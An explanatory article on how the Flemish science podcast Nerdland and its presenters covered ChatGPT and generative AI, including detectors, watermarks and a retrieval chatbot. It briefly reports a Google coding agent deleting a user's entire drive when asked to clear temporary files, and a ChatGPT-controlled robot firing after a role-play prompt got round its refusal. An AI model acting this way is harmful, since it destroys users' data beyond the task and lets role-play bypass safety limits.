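# How the Nerdland podcast covered chatbots and generative AI after ChatGPT

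## The podcast, its presenters and the surviving records

Nerdland is a Dutch-language podcast about science and technology from Flanders, in northern Belgium. Once a month its presenter, the comedian Lieven Scheire, discusses the past month's news with a changing panel in a "maandoverzicht", or monthly review. The series was already well established when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The reviews since then show month by month how a group of science popularisers, most of them not AI specialists, responded to the new technology.

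### Scheire and the monthly review

Scheire was born in 1981 and began a physics degree at Ghent University, but left it for comedy. Cursor's *I dream of soccer robots beating the human world champions*, a 2018 interview in the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology, attributes his leaving to the early success of his comedy group Neveneffecten ("Side Effects"). By the time of the interview, he had put explaining science ahead of comedy because he thought it more urgent. Some later descriptions of him are a little generous for someone who did not finish his degree. His own website calls him a "physicist", and Narkunaite (2026), in *An Interview with Lieven Scheire*, written for a student newspaper in Exeter, calls him "Dr Scheire". Scheire told Narkunaite that he had noticed the rise of pattern recognition in AI five years earlier and had expected it to be the next big thing. That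 would date his interest to around 2021, before ChatGPT, though he was recalling it well after the boom. He now tours with a stage show about AI and has written a beginner's book on neural networks, the trained mathematical models behind most current AI.

According to Cursor, the monthly review was running by June 2018, when its regular topics were genetics, space travel and robotics. Its exact starting date is unclear. In *Building the Ultimate Nerdland Podcast Chatbot with RAG and LLM*, Microsoft's Arne De Proft (2024) counted over 100 episodes by July 2024. A monthly programme would take more than eight years to reach that number, so either Nerdland began around the start of 2016 or the count includes episodes outside the monthly series.

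The January 2026 episode, which lasts about two and a half hours, gives a fair idea of how a review is structured. Nerdland (2026) lists six presenters and 45 entries with starting times. The introduction takes 1 minute 44 seconds and is followed by 37 news items, which average just under four minutes each, so a two-minute item is brief. The shortest, on a crew change aboard the International Space Station and a collapsed launch site in Kazakhstan, takes 51 seconds. The longest, on how many glaciers will survive the century, takes a little over eight minutes. Related items tend to be grouped, with a run of space news and then a block headed "Silicon Valley News" that covers the Metaverse and many robots. The last eight minutes or so cover festival tickets, books, Scheire's British tour and the sponsor.

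The public evidence of the podcast's audience size consists of chart positions. Apple Podcasts ranked Nerdland first in its Belgian science chart in 2026. In the Netherlands, where listeners share the language, PodcastAI's *Spotify Podcasts* ranked it sixteenth among science programmes in January 2025, two places above the BBC's *The Infinite Monkey Cage*. Scheire's website places it among the top three podcasts in Belgium but doesn't name the chart or the date. The only firm headcount is for the related Nerdland Festival, which drew more than 20,000 visitors in 2023. This evidence is compatible with a large audience by Flemish standards, but it would be rash to estimate listener numbers from chart ranks.

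### The panel

Jeroen Baert is the panel's computer scientist. Read My Lips' *Jeroen Baert*, a speakers' agency profile, lists a 2010 engineering degree in computer science and a period of research in KU Leuven's computer graphics group. His research was therefore on images rather than language, but he has the training to follow a technical paper on either. He also performs improv comedy and lectures on AI.

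Baert and Scheire both earn part of their living by talking about AI on stage, but they promote their shows differently. Scheire's website presents AI as a "new superhero of technology" that may become the visitor's friend, butler or psychologist. On his website, Jeroen Baert says he is a bit tired of five years of AI fever and advertises a show that picks apart the hype and dwells on expensive failures. It premieres in Mechelen on 23 October 2026. These are sales texts, and both men are more careful than their advertising suggests. In his book, for example, Scheire asks whether readers should be fascinated, worried or a bit of both. Still, a listener who hears enthusiasm from one and sarcasm from the other is probably hearing a lasting difference in temperament that both men have also built into their stage work.

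Marian Verhelst is the panel member whose research is closest to the technology. KU Leuven's *Marian Verhelst* describes her as a professor at the university and a research director at imec, a microelectronics research institute, who works on chips and other hardware for machine learning. One of her group's projects is hardware that runs large language models with less precise arithmetic. She was on the August 2020 panel, which Nerdland (2020) lists as eight people, but not on the January 2026 one.

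Other regulars come to AI as informed outsiders. Read My Lips' *Peter Berx* describes Berx as a half-time master distiller and half-time "creative entomologist", and he wrote a book on insects with Scheire. Kurt Beheydt's public record suggests an interest in makers, people who design and build their own devices. Rephonic's *Moules de Geek* describes a podcast in which he and Scheire interviewed makers from the television series *Team Scheire*, including one who had built a farm vehicle and another who had looked for a way for a boy with cochlear implants to play sport safely. Hetty Helsmoortel, a long-standing co-presenter, holds a doctorate in health sciences and spent eight years in cancer research at Ghent. The line-up changes from month to month, which matters here because a discussion of a chatbot with Baert or Verhelst differs from one without either.

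### Generative AI, and Nerdland before ChatGPT

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on many examples. A large language model, the part of ChatGPT that writes, is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers train the model further so that what follows a question takes the form of a helpful answer. Nothing in the basic procedure checks a sentence against the facts, so a fluent, persuasive answer can be entirely made up, which people in the field call a hallucination. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are later models from OpenAI. Image generators are also generative AI, but they learn from captioned pictures and produce a picture to fit a description.

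OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020, well before the public took notice of such software. The Nerdland review of January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT, shows how little time the programme could give such a subject. The chapter list in its published notes, which gives a starting time for each subject, includes an item of 1 minute 43 seconds on AI that reads terms and conditions. Making sense of long, tedious text is a natural task for a language model, but the item's title does not show what sort of program it was or whether it wrote anything of its own. The item is a modest baseline for the later episodes, beginning with those of early 2023, such as the February review.

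### What the records can show

The audio is the most complete record. It preserves the explanations, jokes, disagreements and tone of voice, and can be used to confirm who said what, but it is slow to use. If every monthly review since ChatGPT's release were as long as the one from January 2026, there would be about 120 hours of Dutch conversation.

Programme notes are much quicker to consult. For each episode, the makers publish the presenters' names, the subjects and links to further material. The best place to read the notes is the makers' own podcast site. The Internet Archive has a May 2020 copy of their older site, which carried the monthly reviews. Podcast directories such as Podbean reproduce the notes, including the chapter list, and are a reasonable second choice, although their copies do not always include corrections made to the original.

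The chapter list gives the starting time of each item, so an item's length can be calculated by subtracting its starting time from that of the next one. The list shows that a subject came up and for how long, but not what the presenters said about it. For example, a three-minute item from January 2026 is titled, in translation, "ChatGPT wants to but technically can't". The title does not explain what ChatGPT could not do, or whether the panel found this funny or alarming. Occasionally a title does show an attitude. The same episode has an "eyeroll headline of the month", about a humanoid robot controlled by ChatGPT that shoots a person, and the label makes clear what the makers thought of the headline, though not why. The timings also miss remarks about ChatGPT made during items on other subjects, such as robots or schools. Evidence of the presenters' opinions has to come from recorded speech,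 on the podcast or elsewhere, such as a lecture that Baert gave in 2023.

Transcripts would be as complete as the audio and as quick to read as the notes. Microsoft staff generated them automatically for a chatbot about the podcast.

### The Nerdland AI Assistant

Microsoft's *The Nerdland AI Assistant* (3 July 2024) announced a program that answers questions about the podcast's subjects in any language the user chooses. A young group at Microsoft's Belgian and Luxembourg branch built it, including De Proft and Ewoud Smets, who had listened to Nerdland for years. Microsoft intended it for people who half remember an item and cannot find the episode, and for people who do not speak Dutch. The assistant's web address was under Nerdland's own domain, so the podcast's makers had presumably agreed to it.

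The method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The system first looks up relevant passages in a chosen collection, then has a language model answer from those instead of relying on what it learned in training. De Proft described the process in a post two days before the announcement. After someone uploads an episode to Microsoft's cloud storage, software converts the stereo sound to mono, and OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper transcribes it. Another program collects references from the episode's programme notes. An indexing program then cuts the transcript into short passages and attaches details such as the episode's title and sponsor.

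The text has to be cut into passages because a language model can process only a limited amount at once. The limit is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. De Proft gives it as 4,096 tokens for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 128,000 for GPT-4o, and every token costs money. At an ordinary speaking speed of about 150 words a minute, a hundred episodes of two and a half hours contain more than two million words. A typical passage, according to De Proft, is 1,024 characters long, or little more than a minute of talk.

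Another model, ADA, makes the passages searchable by meaning. It converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Texts with similar meanings get positions close together. In De Proft's example, "car" lands near "vehicle" and far from "grass", so a search for "car" can find a passage that only uses "vehicle".

A question goes through similar steps. In De Proft's general scheme, a language model first reduces the question to its intent, because a shorter version often produces better matches. ADA converts this version into a vector, and the search service compares it with the stored passages by both keyword and vector, then returns the best few. GPT-4o uses these passages and the question to write the answer. The builders can adjust how freely the model varies its wording and how strictly it must keep to the passages. They can also give it a standing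 instruction about tone, such as De Proft's example of answering informally and humorously in the manner of a "geeky chatbot". The user can open the sources behind each answer.

De Proft writes that grounding a model in a specific collection ensures that its output rests on factual information, which seems too strong. Whisper can mishear a name. The search can miss the right passage or return only part of it, such as one presenter's claim without a colleague's objection in the next passage. GPT-4o can still add something that nobody said, and the podcast itself may have been wrong. Neither De Proft nor Microsoft gives a test of the assistant's accuracy, so it is unknown how often any of this happened. De Proft calls the assistant a basic yet functional system, built in limited time, and lists systematically improving its answers among the possible next steps.

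The assistant is useful for finding episodes in which the presenters discuss AI, but the recordings are a better source for what they said. The assistant's answers are paraphrases by GPT-4o and may include jokes the presenters didn't make. De Proft mentions transcription settings for language and punctuation but not for separating voices, so even an accurate passage may not show whether Scheire or Baert was speaking. The assistant was open to the public in July 2024, but it is unclear whether it still is in late 2026.

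## What the programme notes show about AI coverage

Complete chapter lists are available for three monthly reviews from after ChatGPT's release: February 2023, July 2023 and January 2026. They contain 14 items whose titles mention AI or clearly refer to it, lasting about 66 minutes in total. This is a small sample from about four years of monthly programmes. It misses December 2022 and January 2023, when the panel had its first chances to discuss ChatGPT, and April 2023, the first review after OpenAI released GPT-4. The notes for February 2024 list a sponsor but no subjects (Nerdland, 2024). The count also leaves out March 2024, because an automatic summary is a poor substitute for the makers' own list.

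### The AI block of February 2023

ChatGPT was about two months old when the February 2023 review appeared. *Overstelpen computers ons straks met onzin?* ("Will computers soon swamp us with nonsense?"), an article in the Dutch language magazine Onze Taal, repeats a report that a million people signed up within five days. Nerdland gave the subject its own block, "AI Nieuws", which runs for 38 and a half minutes (30:19 to 1:08:49), about 30% of the episode before the closing sponsor message.

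| Item | Length |
|---|---|
| Opening of the block | 1:26 |
| Google recalls its founders | 0:36 |
| Microsoft invests in OpenAI | 6:08 |
| Nick Cave's anger at ChatGPT | 4:19 |
| Detecting GPT texts | 13:28 |
| DoNotPay's "AI lawyer" | 3:58 |
| MusicLM | 5:40 |
| The EU AI Act | 2:55 |

The detector item takes up more than a third of the block. The other six items average just under four minutes, an ordinary length for Nerdland.

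Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their daily roles in 2019, but the New York Times reported in January 2023 that the company had asked them to help with its response to ChatGPT. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and an advertisement for it contained a factual error about the James Webb telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Brin returned to regular work, on the Gemini models that later replaced Bard's original ones. The podcast spent only 36 seconds on the story, but most of these events had not happened yet.

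The second-longest slot went to Microsoft's "multibillion dollar" investment in OpenAI, announced on 23 January 2023. The press reported the amount as $10 billion. Of the business stories, this one had the longest-lasting consequences. Within weeks Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and it later built OpenAI's models into Word and its other office software. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with a stake of about 27%.

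Two items concerned music. A fan had sent the Australian songwriter Nick Cave a lyric that ChatGPT had written in his style, and Cave replied on his website that it was "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human". He objected that songs come out of suffering, and that a program does not suffer. In 2025 he wrote that an AI-animated video for his song "Tupelo" had softened his view of the technology as an artistic tool.

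MusicLM was a Google research system that turned a written description into music. One model converted the description into numbers that could also represent matching music, a second laid out the melody and rhythm over time, and a third filled in the fine detail of the sound. Google had trained it on 280,000 hours of recordings. It published samples in January 2023 but did not release the system, partly because about 1% of the outputs its researchers checked were close matches to training material. It opened a public trial in May. Concern about copying continued, and in 2024 the large record companies sued two newer music generators, Suno and Udio. Some of the record companies later settled in exchange for licensing deals.

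The "AI lawyer" story has the clearest outcome. DoNotPay, an American company that sold automated help with parking fines and similar disputes, planned to have a defendant in a traffic case wear an earpiece and repeat what its software told them. Its founder, Joshua Browder, called off the plan in late January 2023, saying state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of advertising a robot lawyer without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

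The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, was still a draft when Nerdland covered it in under three minutes. The European Commission had written it in 2021, before chatbots were a public concern, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Almost four years after Nerdland's coverage, the rules for high-risk systems, in fields such as recruitment and education, do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

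### How AI-text detectors work, and why they err

An AI-text detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In early January 2023, Edward Tian, a student at Princeton, put GPTZero online. Two academic groups published new detection methods that month, and OpenAI released its own detector on the 31st. The chapter title, on detecting GPT texts, does not show which of these the panel discussed. Detectors attracted public interest because teachers who set written homework now had a reason to want one.

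The simplest method measures how predictable a text is. A detector can run a language model over a finished text and record how probable the model found each word. The usual summary is called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word pieces, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. The perplexity is 5 if every word had a probability of one in five, and 50 if every word had a probability of one in fifty. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so a low score counts as evidence that a machine wrote the text. GPTZero also measured how much the score varied from sentence to sentence, because people tend to mix plain sentences with odd ones. A detector usually has no access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so it has to use another model's instead.

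DetectGPT, one of the academic methods, refines this idea by making many slightly reworded copies of a text and comparing their probabilities with the original's. Rewording usually makes a machine's text less probable, because the original wording was already likely, but it may raise or lower the probability of a person's text.

OpenAI built its detector by training a language model to tell human and machine texts apart, using many pairs of texts on the same subject. Such a classifier can pick up patterns that nobody has described, but it may fail on kinds of writing missing from its training examples.

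A watermark works differently, because the chatbot's maker has to add it while the text is being written. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes a scheme in which the software uses each word to divide the possible next words at random into a "green" and a "red" list, and slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice this, but someone who knows the rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, give or take 7 or so. Fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts of that length would contain 140 or more by chance. The method only detects text from chatbots whose makers add the watermark.

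Most of the errors follow from the methods, because human writing can also be predictable, for example when it is formal or the writer has a limited vocabulary. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the foreign students' essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%. Famous texts cause a related problem. Detectors have flagged the US Constitution, which appears so often in language models' training data that the models assign a high probability to every word.

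Detectors are also easy to evade. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text*, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used a second model to reword machine-generated texts. This cut the share of those texts that DetectGPT detected from about 70% to under 5%, with the threshold set so that it would wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

OpenAI reported that its detector caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If a chatbot wrote 20 of 100 essays, a teacher who relied on the detector would catch about five of those and wrongly accuse about seven students, so most of the accusations would be false. OpenAI warned that the tool was unreliable on short texts and recommended it only for English, which made it a poor choice for a Flemish school. The company withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

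Detectors have improved a good deal since. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an older open-source one. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors in either direction on medium and long passages, while the open-source tool wrongly flagged a large share of the human texts. The general verdict of 2023, that detectors do not work, is therefore out of date for the best products but still holds for weaker ones. Even a good detector is a weak basis for punishing somebody. Vanderbilt University switched off the detector in its plagiarism software in 2023 after calculating that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers a year. Detection also leaves open how much help a student may have from a chatbot.

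### July 2023: heat cameras and QR codes

The July 2023 list has two relevant items. The first, 5 minutes 18 seconds on stealing passwords with a heat camera and AI, was probably about ThermoSecure, a system from the University of Glasgow. Fingers warm the keys they touch, and the most recently pressed keys are the warmest. ThermoSecure finds the warm keys in a thermal photograph and works out a likely order in which they were pressed. Its developers reported that it recovered 86% of passwords from photographs taken within 20 seconds, and 62% after a minute. The system only recognises a pattern, so the item counts as coverage of AI but not of generative AI.

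The second item, on artistic QR codes, lasts 8 minutes 48 seconds, longer than any item in the February block except the one on detectors. An image generator very probably made the codes. In June 2023 a developer posted pictures online that looked like Japanese illustrations but also worked as QR codes. They were made with Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, and an add-on called ControlNet.

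Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a description, until a picture remains. ControlNet adds a second guide, the QR code's pattern of light and dark squares, so a dark square might become a fold in a robe or a shadow under a roof. The user has to balance the two, because too much weight on the pattern gives an ordinary QR code with some decoration, while too little gives a fine picture that no phone can read. QR codes have long carried spare information so that a damaged label still scans. At the highest setting, a phone can recover the message with up to about 30% of the code unreadable, which leaves room for the picture to depart from the exact pattern.

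### January 2026: agents and vibe coding

By January 2026 the subjects had changed. Nerdland lists four AI items in a row in the episode, from 1:40:01 to 1:52:08, and an earlier one about a robot. The five items take 15 minutes 21 seconds, about 10% of the time before the sponsor message.

The run opens with 2 minutes 13 seconds on a Google AI that wiped a user's entire hard disk and then apologised dramatically. This matches a case from late 2025 involving Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Antigravity is an agent, which means it can run commands on a computer as well as write text. A user had asked it to clear some temporary files, and it deleted everything on the drive. He had chosen a setting that let it act without asking permission. An agent's mistakes can damage a computer directly, whereas a made-up answer from the ChatGPT of 2023 could only mislead its reader.

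The longest item in the group follows the short ChatGPT item with the cryptic title and spends 4 minutes 19 seconds on "vibe coding". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for describing a program to a language model and accepting the code it writes without reading it closely. People who can't program can make working software this way, but it is hard for them to notice when something is wrong with it. The next item, at 2 minutes 34 seconds, is about a Chinese app for the same purpose. The app may have been LingGuang, from the payments company Ant Group, which had over a million downloads within days of its launch in November 2025.

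The robot item, at 3 minutes 14 seconds, is the "eyeroll headline" about a ChatGPT-controlled humanoid shooting a person. The likely source is a video from the YouTube channel InsideAI, in which a robot with a toy-like pellet gun refuses to fire at the presenter, then fires when he asks it to play a role. The weakness was real, because people had been using role-play to get around chatbots' restrictions since the first weeks of ChatGPT.

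Counting items by title probably misses some AI coverage. The same episode has 3 minutes 35 seconds on the rising price of RAM, the working memory in computers. Demand from AI data centres was a main cause of that rise in late 2025, so the panel may well have discussed AI there too. Including this item would bring the AI share to nearly 13%.

### The subjects by type

Sorting the 14 items takes some judgement. The table below lists MusicLM under art because Google had not yet released it as a product, and the detectors under misuse because their main purpose was to catch cheating.

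| Type | Items | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Art | Nick Cave, MusicLM, QR codes | 18:47 |
| Misuse and its detection | GPT texts, heat camera | 18:46 |
| Law | DoNotPay, AI Act | 6:53 |
| Products and their use | Vibe coding, Chinese app | 6:53 |
| Business | Google's founders, Microsoft and OpenAI | 6:44 |
| Failures and unsafe behaviour | Wiped disk, robot | 5:27 |
| Unclear from the title | ChatGPT | 3:01 |
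| Scientific use | None | 0:00 |

The empty last row is surprising for a science podcast, but three episodes are far too few to conclude that Nerdland neglected AI in research. An item about whales or planets could also involve an AI method that isn't in the notes. The art total is slightly more reliable because it comes from three items in two episodes. Most of the misuse total comes from the one long discussion of detectors.

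AI's share of the programme fell from 30% in February 2023 to about 10% in January 2026, but these figures aren't enough to show a loss of interest. February 2023 followed one of the busiest months for AI news up to that point, and the sample doesn't show what a typical review of 2024 or 2025 looked like. The transcripts and timestamps that Microsoft collected for its assistant would be a much better basis for a count.

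## How the presenters explained, tested and judged AI

Nobody appears to have published a transcript, or even a long quotation, of what the presenters said in Nerdland episodes about ChatGPT, GPT-4 or image generators. There is also no public record of an on-air test with its prompt and result. But Baert and Scheire have said a lot about AI outside the podcast. The main evidence for Baert's views is a set of lecture slides from September 2023, and for Scheire's it is his theatre show and the interviews he gave around his British tour in March 2026. The two-and-a-half-year gap matters because some remarks that were fair about chatbots in 2023 were wrong by 2026.

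### Definitions, dogs and cats

Baert opens *Artificial Intelligence*, his lecture for librarians, with questions people ask him, such as whether there is AI in their microwave and whether it threatens their job, their country or humanity. He then quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called AI the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Baert dates this definition to 1955, when McCarthy coined the term, but the wording is from decades later. He eventually defines AI himself as a computer performing actions that an unbiased observer perceives as intelligent or creative.

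This definition depends only on how the behaviour looks from outside, so Baert can call ChatGPT AI and still deny that it understands anything. In *ChatGPT*, the computational linguist Daelemans (2023) left open whether a model with no intentions, consciousness or wish to communicate can be creative, however good its poems are, but this definition settles the question rather quickly.

Scheire is more suspicious of the term. He told What's On, a British listings magazine, that "artificial intelligence" is mostly clever marketing for a new kind of software that is exceptionally good at recognising patterns. He has a point, since McCarthy later said he had invented the term while trying to get money for a summer workshop.

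Baert uses photographs of Poncho, apparently his dog, to explain how such software learns. A photograph goes into the network as numbers, such as 42, 38, 38, which look like the red, green and blue values of one dark pixel. The network multiplies the numbers by adjustable "weights", adds up the results and passes the sums on, until it produces one score for "Poncho" and one for "not Poncho". People have already labelled the training photographs. If a photograph shows Poncho, the training software shifts the weights slightly to raise the first score and lower the second. For any other photograph it does the reverse. After enough examples, the network can score a picture that nobody has labelled. The explanation is accurate, but it leaves out how the software works out which way to move each weight, which takes calculus that much of the audience probably wouldn't have followed.

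Scheire uses cats to explain image recognition in his AI show, which he toured in Belgium and the Netherlands for two years before taking it to Britain. In What's On's *Brits, I'm coming your way!*, he put its audience at over 175,000 people. Gilroy described the Bristol performance for a student newspaper in *Lieven Scheire review*. According to Gilroy, the network gives each one and zero in the picture file a value, perhaps plus 10 for a cat and minus 10 for anything else, and repeats the process over many layers. Taken literally, this would fail if the cat moved to the other side of the picture. In a typical image-recognition network, the early layers respond to small patterns such as edges wherever they occur, and later layers combine these into ears and whiskers. Scheire may well have explained this on stage, since the wording is Gilroy's.

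Gilroy also came away with two surprising claims. The first was that an AI system mastered chess in about four hours by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this in 2017, though it needed thousands of specialised processors. The second, that pigeons controlled the first guided missile, is false. During the Second World War the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer a bomb by pecking at an image of the target, but the American military never used them, and Germany was already using guided bombs in 1943.

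In Beyond the Joke's *Rarely Asked Questions*, Scheire calls himself a translator of the language of science. During the harder parts of the show, he tells the audience they can go into standby mode.

### What a chatbot does with a question

Baert's central claim about chatbots is that they respond to a question with what the answer to such questions usually looks like, rather than answering it. A large language model works with the form of language and has no access to the meaning, so he calls it a language model, "not a knowledge model". One of his slides introduces a thought experiment with the Dutch words "de", "het", "en" and "een". The idea is probably that someone who knew no Dutch could see from a pile of books that these words are common, and learn where they tend to go, without learning what they mean.

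According to Gilroy, Scheire compares a chatbot to the suggested words above a phone's keyboard, except that the chatbot predicts its own next word. Both men are right about the basic procedure. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh explains it in much the same way in SKEPP's *Misvattingen over artificiële intelligentie* ("Misconceptions about artificial intelligence"), a set of expert answers in a Flemish sceptics' magazine. He adds that people know a chatbot can be wrong but keep forgetting it while using one.

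Baert's slides have dated most on reasoning. They include the closest thing to a documented test by a Nerdland presenter, a chatbot's attempt at an old puzzle. Someone has to get a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. Left alone together, the fox eats the chicken, or the chicken eats the grain. The solution requires bringing the chicken back once. In the answer Baert showed, the chicken changed banks without being carried, the grain never moved, and the fox and the chicken were repeatedly alone together. The chatbot had apparently produced something in the style of a solution without keeping track of what was on which bank. Elsewhere in the lecture, Baert says more generally that a language model has no reasoning or thought process.

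The rule fitted that answer but did not last. From 2024, developers used trial and error on problems with checkable answers to train models to write out intermediate steps and correct them before replying. An OpenAI model has since solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem concerns a given number of points on a flat surface and how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart. The model disproved an important conjecture about it. It could not have copied the solution from its training text, because nobody had found one.

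The weak step in Baert's argument is inferring what a model can do from how developers train it. A program will predict the next line of a correct solution better if it can work the solution out, so training on the form of text can produce something that does the job of reasoning. People can still disagree about whether to call this understanding.

Another slide shows π to 49 decimal places, and Baert then compares a "30 billion dollar" model with four lines of Python code. His point seems to be that a short program can reliably calculate what an expensive language model only imitates. That is still true, but chatbots can now write and run such code themselves. Paying ChatGPT users had this feature in July 2023, two months before the lecture.

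His warnings about accuracy have held up better. He told the librarians that ChatGPT makes up sources and references, which is a nuisance for them because visitors then ask for the books. He dislikes the words "mistake" and "hallucination" because he thinks they treat the program as a person. The objection is sensible, since the program produces true and false sentences by the same procedure. Many chatbots can now search the web and link to real pages, but the reader still has to check that the page supports the claim.

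Scheire's explanation of where a chatbot's opinions come from is weaker. His interviewer at What's On had asked an AI system whether people should fear AI, and said the answer quickly turned very dark. Scheire replied that language models echo what the average internet user writes. Vincent Ginis, another of SKEPP's experts, disagrees that generative AI only produces a blurry copy of its training data, arguing that it can also produce new results for a particular context.

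Scheire's reply also leaves out the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the better-rated ones. Baert does cover it, saying it takes "lots and lots of humans" and borrowing a joke that AI is just someone else's labour. He also recalls Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that learned from Twitter users and was posting racist messages within a day.

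### What they would use it for

Despite his scepticism, Baert recommends chatbots for rewriting letters, changing the tone of a text, explaining or writing bits of code, brainstorming and getting past an empty page. He suggests that users ask whether the tool saves time or energy, where in the process to involve themselves and which parts need extra care. This is good advice, and it does not depend on his views about reasoning. He also sees promise in AI for medical diagnosis, predicting protein shapes and accessibility. He thinks chat is a bad interface for AI.

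Baert's list of uses ends with "Automate The Boring Stuff". This is also the title of a well-known Python manual, so he may have meant having the chatbot write a program for the boring task. In SKEPP's article, Ginis argues that boring, repetitive work, such as entering his students' final marks in the university's system, is often a poor fit for generative AI because it leaves no room for made-up results. Having the chatbot write a program avoids much of this problem, because a finished program treats every student's mark in the same way and its user can test it first.

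Lieven Scheire uses a wider range of examples because his show is about AI in general. In its publicity, he points out that people already obey AI systems when they follow a route from the navigation app Waze or let a filter sort their email, and that some judges already consult AI on sentencing. He told What's On that AI can now automate tasks that older software could not handle, such as picking fruit. The description of his book on his website advises readers to get to know AI and then decide whether, and how, to use it, though the option of not using it is easy to miss amid the talk of superheroes and guardian angels.

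### Hype and the pace of progress

Both men distrust the sales talk, but Baert has made it his subject. By September 2023 he had a slide that read "the AI honeymoon is over", and he followed it with reasons why data can be hard to use, such as being in the wrong format, noisy or not digital. He has also lectured on generative AI to doctoral researchers at UHasselt, the university in Hasselt, and to the public at Nationaal Park Hoge Kempen's *Cosmic Café*, which was advertised as a humorous and critical look at the buzz. Three years after the librarians' lecture, his website's publicity for his stage show *Bedankt voor uw data* ("Thank you for your data") calls it a big "if" whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will ever take over. His public position seems to have changed very little since 2023, although the systems have changed a great deal.

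Scheire leaves more questions open. In the publicity for his show, the answer to whether computers can think and reason as people do is "not yet, and maybe they never will". He considers it far from certain that AI and robots will bring a fully automated utopia. But he told What's On that AI is not a fad and that even existing systems are valuable.

In the same interview he said that the newest models, such as GPT-5 from August 2025, were not much better than the previous ones, and wondered whether the period of rapid progress was over. The solution of the unit distance problem made clear that it was not. He says he adapts the show as new developments arrive. Neither man seems to have publicly reversed an earlier judgement about AI.

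He is firmer about consciousness, which he also discussed as a guest on Global Player's *#62 The Somethingist*. In the What's On interview he says that language models have no consciousness, then adds that nobody knows what causes it in humans. If nobody knows the cause, it is hard to be sure that language models lack consciousness. He may still be right, but explaining next-word prediction cannot settle the question.

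### Work, deception and copyright

Baert's lecture includes the question "Will I be replaced by Artificial Intelligence?", which he answers with "You are not a stochastic parrot". The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors introduced the phrase in 2021 for a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Baert is telling his listeners that they do more than that. His answer is kind, but it doesn't quite address the question, because an employer considering replacing a translator will look at the quality and price of the work and may not care whether the software understands it.

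Scheire calls AI the "loom" of knowledge work. He told What's On that weaving machines brought large gains in efficiency and massive protests, but manual labour has not disappeared. If AI brings similar gains, society could move towards a four-day working week. The comparison is good but less comforting than he makes it sound. Manual labour as a whole survived, but the number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from roughly 240,000 around 1820 to fewer than 10,000 by the early 1860s, and their wages had collapsed long before then. A shorter week would also depend on employers sharing the gains, which they might not do.

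Baert pays more attention to deception. He lists malware, leaks of private information, endless variations on phishing messages and the speed at which people can now produce fake news. He also had software from the company ElevenLabs imitate his voice, an effective demonstration for an audience that knows him from a podcast. These concerns have held up well because each becomes more serious as the systems improve.

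He speaks of theft disguised as disruption and divides copyright into two problems. The first is what goes into a model, since developers took books and web pages with unclear or merely implied permission. The second is what comes out. His example is a computer-generated picture of a raccoon with a bass guitar at the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and he leaves its copyright status open.

American courts have since partly supported that accusation. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but had no right to build a library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. As for the raccoon, the US Copyright Office holds that a prompt alone does not make someone the author of a picture.

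### Loss of control

The two presenters differ most in how they treat the fear that AI could escape human control. Baert puts it under "Doom & Gloom" and calls such talk hypocritical, a distraction, marketing and a way of ignoring current problems. One slide shows a "scary thing" with a caption in which AI companies ask not to be regulated or fined while they move it. He would rather discuss monopoly, secretive training and "bias laundering", in which a prejudiced decision passes for a neutral one because it came from a computer.

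The argument still has supporters in Flanders. In *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, published in the investigative magazine Apache, Walraven (2026) argues that a focus on hypothetical risks hides the harm AI already does. He points to talks in September 2026 between President Trump and technology leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, which produced an agreement of little more than 300 words to prevent a catastrophe that the industry itself had predicted.

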